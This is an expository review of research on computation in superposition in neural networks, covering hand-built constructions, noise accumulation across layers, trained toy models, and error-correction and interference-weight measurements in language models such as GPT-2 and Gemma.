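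*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a construction for real-valued computation in superposition with zero error when z = 1. It divides a layer into D/d blocks of width d and assigns each circuit its own pair of blocks, i and j. The signal starts in block i. A large negative bias then silences every block of the next layer except j, so the signal moves from i to j through weights that belong to this circuit alone. At the next layer it moves back to i in the same way, and it continues to alternate between the two blocks. There are (D/d)² pairs, so the network holds exactly that many circuits, though it needs some extra neurons to encode the pair and a few extra layers to load and unload the signal.

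The method doesn't extend directly to several active circuits. If a second circuit uses blocks p and q, then j and q are both open at the next layer, and the signal in i interferes with q through the weights of the circuit assigned to the pair i and q. For one active circuit, however, the construction shows that the accumulating error comes from the 2025 embedding and isn't inherent to real-valued signals.

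Gibson is sceptical of constructions that tolerate any noise in intermediate layers, because neural networks can greatly amplify small changes, which makes the hidden constants in asymptotic results large. The 2025 formula is vulnerable to this objection because its fifth assumption rules out such amplification. If an active circuit doubled its errors at each layer, they would grow exponentially even without further interference.

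Participants in the discussion under *Ping pong computation in superposition* also objected to the setup itself. If we can choose the input encoding freely, it could include a description of the circuit's weights, and the network would only need to emulate the circuit described. The network's parameters would then no longer limit the number of circuits. One participant agreed that this was a good argument against the setup and suggested, as a partial fix, considering only circuits that are very deep for their width.

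### Does each circuit have to use few neurons?

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that any network of plain layers that computes in superposition over several layers will give each circuit only a small share of the network's neurons. Any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. If the active circuits in the example used most of the layer, most neurons would have to stay open, and noise would again pass freely between inactive circuits. The prediction covers only plain layers. They have not examined whether other components of modern networks, such as normalisation, could reduce noise differently.

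The prediction can hold even when many neurons are active at once. In the language model GPT-2, about 20% of these neurons are active on a typical input, far more than in the construction. A step made from two ReLUs, like those in the correction layer, is flat at the top as well as at the bottom, so noise doesn't get through in the upper flat part even though both neurons are on.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained one layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with a loss that heavily penalizes large errors. Each input came to use only 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. The remaining weights were slightly negative, so an active input left the neurons it didn't use at zero. Low overlap also helped, because when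 they replaced the learned pattern with artificial ones, rearranging the best of these to reduce overlaps lowered its loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times that of the trained network.

The network in *Compressed Computation* instead learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributed to every output. It had 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, and the circuit stayed dense even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. The paper's explanation is that a dense circuit averages over more neurons. By its estimates, with s active inputs, the variance of a read-off is of order s²/D in the dense circuit and about s/(√D·log²m) in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. The sparse construction therefore has the larger variance when s is small.

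Neither result is a good test of the prediction, because both networks have a single layer of neurons and receive clean inputs. The noise that sparse allocation is supposed to block appears only from layer 2. The dense network could spread each computation widely because no later layer would receive the resulting noise. The sparse network must have become sparse for another reason, probably because its loss penalized large overlaps heavily. A fairer test adds noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, and in Linsefors's preliminary runs this produced sparse connections where clean inputs had not.

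## What hand-built and trained networks show

Under the 2025 repair, the mean squared error of an active circuit should grow by about the same amount at every layer, as long as inactive circuits stay silent. Linsefors and Bushnaq tested this prediction on a hand-built network that rotates many small vectors, each by its own angle.

### Conditional rotations

Each small circuit turns a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by a fixed random angle at every layer, five times in all. It does so only if its on-indicator α is 1, which keeps an inactive circuit from passing on small noise. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

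ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

With α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. With α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is zero for any noise r smaller than 1.

The circuit must also pass α itself to the next layer. One neuron might seem enough for a single 0 or 1, but that neuron would have to output 0 for small noise around 0 and still output 1 when α = 1. Its slope must therefore be greater than one, which amplifies errors around 1. ReLU(2α − 1), for example, doubles them. A reading of 0.95 becomes 0.9, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and at the fifth layer the circuit switches off. Two neurons can form a step instead:

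ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This function is 0 up to α = 0.25, rises to 1 at α = 0.75 and stays there, so it removes any error smaller than 0.25. Each circuit has width d = 4, with two neurons for the vector and two for the on-indicator.

The large network had D = 1,000 neurons per layer, with S = 6 copies of each circuit neuron. It held T = 557 circuits, the most the allocation scheme could place at that width and redundancy. Only 250 would fit if circuits did not share neurons. The on-indicator weights are the same in every circuit, which breaks the assumption that different circuits have uncorrelated weights. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore embedded the average of all the circuits' weights separately, in a matrix balanced so that its interference averages out to zero.

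They ran each circuit alone, then ran 55,700 random pairs and 55,700 random triples. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the mean, so the table gives the number of rotations before the error reaches 1.

| Active circuits (z) | Rotations the average circuit gets through | Rotations every circuit gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

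With one active circuit, the formula predicted the error well at the first layer, but the measured error then grew faster than linearly. The formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error had reached 1 by then. With two active circuits, the formula predicts about fifteen times as much error, mainly because the on-indicators send a stronger signal into the shared neurons than the rotating vectors do.

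### How the noise runs away

Linsefors and Bushnaq think the failure starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits. Once noise pushes one of these above 0.25, the step no longer removes it, and neurons that should be inactive turn on. These neurons let in more noise, which pushes other on-indicators over the threshold. They call this a "seizure", and it raises the fraction of active neurons above the level expected when noise is small. The on-indicators of active circuits fail later because noise that shifts both of their neurons equally cancels in the subtraction.

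An inactive circuit that shares neurons with one active circuit reads a sixth of that circuit's on-indicator, or 0.17. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so the step removes it. If the inactive circuit shares neurons with two active circuits, it reads 0.33, which gets through. For a typical pair of active circuits, about ten of the 555 inactive ones should share neurons with both. Each large neuron also adds up the noise from the roughly 13 circuits it serves, so it can switch on even if every on-indicator reads below 0.25.

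According to Linsefors, the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. Here D/d is 250, so T must be below 0.004 × 250² = 250. That is also the number of circuits that fit with separate neurons, so at this width the stable range ends where superposition begins. Linsefors acknowledged that the networks she could run on a laptop leave little room for superposition, and she expects larger ones to avoid the runaway. If the same cut-off held at D = 10,000, which the experiment did not test, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as with separate neurons.

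### Possible repairs

One commenter suggested giving each circuit several redundant on-indicators and applying the step to their average. Linsefors agreed that shifting capacity towards the on-indicators might help, but it makes each circuit wider. Going from two on-indicator neurons to four raises d from 4 to 6, which cuts the theoretical capacity of D²/d² by more than half. With 557 circuits at this width, each on-indicator can't be spread over more than six large neurons, because the allocation scheme could no longer ensure that any two circuits share at most one neuron.

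Another option is to store the on-indicators in superposition at the start and copy them forward unchanged. No layer recomputes them, so errors in them can't grow out of control. This works only if the input already determines which circuits will be active at every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoided this option because they wanted to test a general method, and Linsefors expects that in real networks the choice of later circuits depends on earlier results. The commenter replied that even a rough early list would help by ruling out most circuits, and argued that GPT-2 small already has a summary of a text's topic and style after its first attention layer.

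Extra error-correction layers could also clean the on-indicators, though not the rotated vectors unless their angles came from a fixed set.

Gibson's alternating blocks need no on-indicators and have no error to correct. At D = 1,000 and d = 4, they would hold 62,500 circuits, provided only one is active at a time. The network also needs a code for the active circuit's two blocks. *Ping pong computation in superposition* encodes one block as a list with an entry for every block, here 250 numbers, and the other as a binary number, here eight digits. The two blocks swap formats at each layer. The binary number is enough to silence every block except one, but setting biases that depend on the circuit requires the long list. Gibson tested only single-layer networks. This matters less than it would for a noisy construction, because the output has the same format as the input and contains no error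 for the next layer to amplify.

### What training finds in a single layer

Most experiments with trained networks use one layer of neurons, so they can't show noise accumulating across layers. Linsefors's preliminary runs with noisy inputs partly address this limitation. They led to sparse connections, but she gives no figures. She also thinks the squared error she used for training was probably the wrong loss, because it lets a network place two circuits on the same neurons without separating them.

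Newgas trained a dense network for *Compressed Computation* with three inputs active at a time, and almost every weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups: both weights positive, both negative, and two mixed groups. Adding the average outputs of the first two groups and subtracting those of the mixed groups gives a signal only when both inputs are present. When about ten or more inputs were active, training started to produce cruder solutions, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

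Newgas's approximate variance formula suggests a typical read-off error of roughly 0.2 for three active inputs, if the ReLU cuts the noise variance by about two thirds. An error of that size may be acceptable in a final output, but a second layer of ANDs could double it.

A low loss doesn't prove that a network computes in superposition. An earlier toy model appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. Its loss was about 0.06 per input, below the naive loss of 0.0833 for a network that computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, according to an early forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025). The paper traced this advantage to a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons and mixed them slightly, so the network was also learning to undo a linear mixture. When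 the researchers removed the mixing from the task, the advantage disappeared. A model trained with mixing immediately returned to the naive loss when they continued its training without it.

The 2026 version with a fourth-power loss, which also drops this connection, does share neurons between inputs. *Compressed computation under L4 loss is likely computation in superposition* reports that every loss exponent tried above 2 led to the same kind of solution. The network's outputs are systematically too small, which limits how much an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. This reduces interference in one layer, but in a deep network a later layer would have to scale the signal back up, and the noise with it. The study leaves open whether error-correction layers appear in deeper networks.

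*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), another of Gibson's experiments, comes closest to showing a learned rounding step. A one-layer network received a weighted sum of several tokens (pieces of text) and had to give each of them equal probability. It learned to assign each token a small random set of neurons. Where sets overlapped, the incoming values varied widely, but the hidden layer squeezed them into a narrow range, so each neuron roughly indicated whether any of the tokens used it. Occasionally the sets of the tokens in the sum together covered the set of an absent token, and the network added that token to its output. Training can therefore find a layer that turns uneven sums into nearly boolean values. But this network sends those values directly to the output, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a layer would stop errors from building up.

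### Signs of error correction in language models

Language models have enough layers for noise to accumulate, but nobody has a list of their true features. Researchers can still disturb a model's internal vector at an early layer and measure how much the later layers change. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 small on ten-token texts, rotating the vector before the second layer towards random directions without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when he started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

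A plateau would be hard to explain if each of the remaining eleven layers amplified small errors, but it is only weak evidence for the kind of error correction superposition requires. A commenter pointed out that a model could show the same behaviour without superposition, just by working correctly on ordinary text and representing features as directions. Heimersheim accepted that superposition need not be the cause, but thought the result still required some form of error correction. He also found that rotating towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating towards a random direction. He later became less confident in this result because follow-up work suggested that differences between the baselines might explain much of it.

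A 2025 follow-up, *Activation plateaus*, located the effect in the layers of neurons. Holding the outputs of those layers fixed during the disturbance removed the plateaus. Holding fixed the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, made little difference. Under the theory, a correction mechanism would be in the layers of neurons, but general robustness could also arise there.

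If a model protects features while suppressing other disturbances, a shift along one feature should have more effect than an equally large shift split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this more specific prediction by disturbing the vector at layer 2 and measuring the response at the second-to-last layer. They estimated feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they measured how far they could push along either direction, or a mixture of the two, before the response crossed a threshold.

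They summarize the result as an exponent p. At p = 2, mixtures have as much effect as single directions, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. Such a response can't favour more directions than the vector has dimensions, so it can't protect all the features in superposition. Above 2, mixtures need a larger push. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found these averages:

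| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features automatically | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions from a search for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other language models, but the effect is small. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than a single direction. If each feature had its own independent threshold, the figure would be 41%. Part of the gap may come from imperfect estimates of the features. In a small denoising network with known features, based on Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), true feature directions gave higher exponents, which fell towards 2 as the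 directions moved away from the features. That network had random weights and only two fitted numbers, so the test can check the measurement but can't show what training would find.

These experiments are more relevant to depth than the one-layer toy models because the disturbance passes through almost the whole model. However, they test a single disturbance at an early layer, while superposition would add new interference at every layer. The model might also be moving unusual vectors back towards typical ones without correcting individual features. Preliminary attempts to find features by maximizing p produced directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

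### Interference in a trained model's weights

Researchers can also measure interference in the weights themselves. When features overlap, so do the connections between them, and some pairs of features end up with a connection that does nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced this in small networks and proposed identifying such weights by removing each one and checking whether the loss improves. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the idea to a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, all of which pass through a shared 256-dimensional vector.

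For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The connection persists because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all the connections with the largest effects were helpful, and within each type of connection, the strongest helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, about 48% helped on average, so the useful connections still far outnumber the model's original parameters.

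Training therefore kept the damage from interference small without removing the interfering weights. In this model, competing signals at the output can outweigh the effect of an interfering weight. A deeper model would pass some of this interference to later layers, and results from a one-layer model don't show how much would remain there.

Larger models may also contain fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. Bushnaq is splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent components, and his early results suggest that a layer rarely has more of the simplest components than it has neurons. He and Linsefors suspect that much of what looks like separate memorization is shared. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the two lookups could use the same neurons. In *Computation in superposition*, a small network trained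 to recognize valid pairs of first and last names relied only partly on the predicted superposed mechanism. Some of its neurons used a method without superposition, in which two neurons can memorize any number of pairs.
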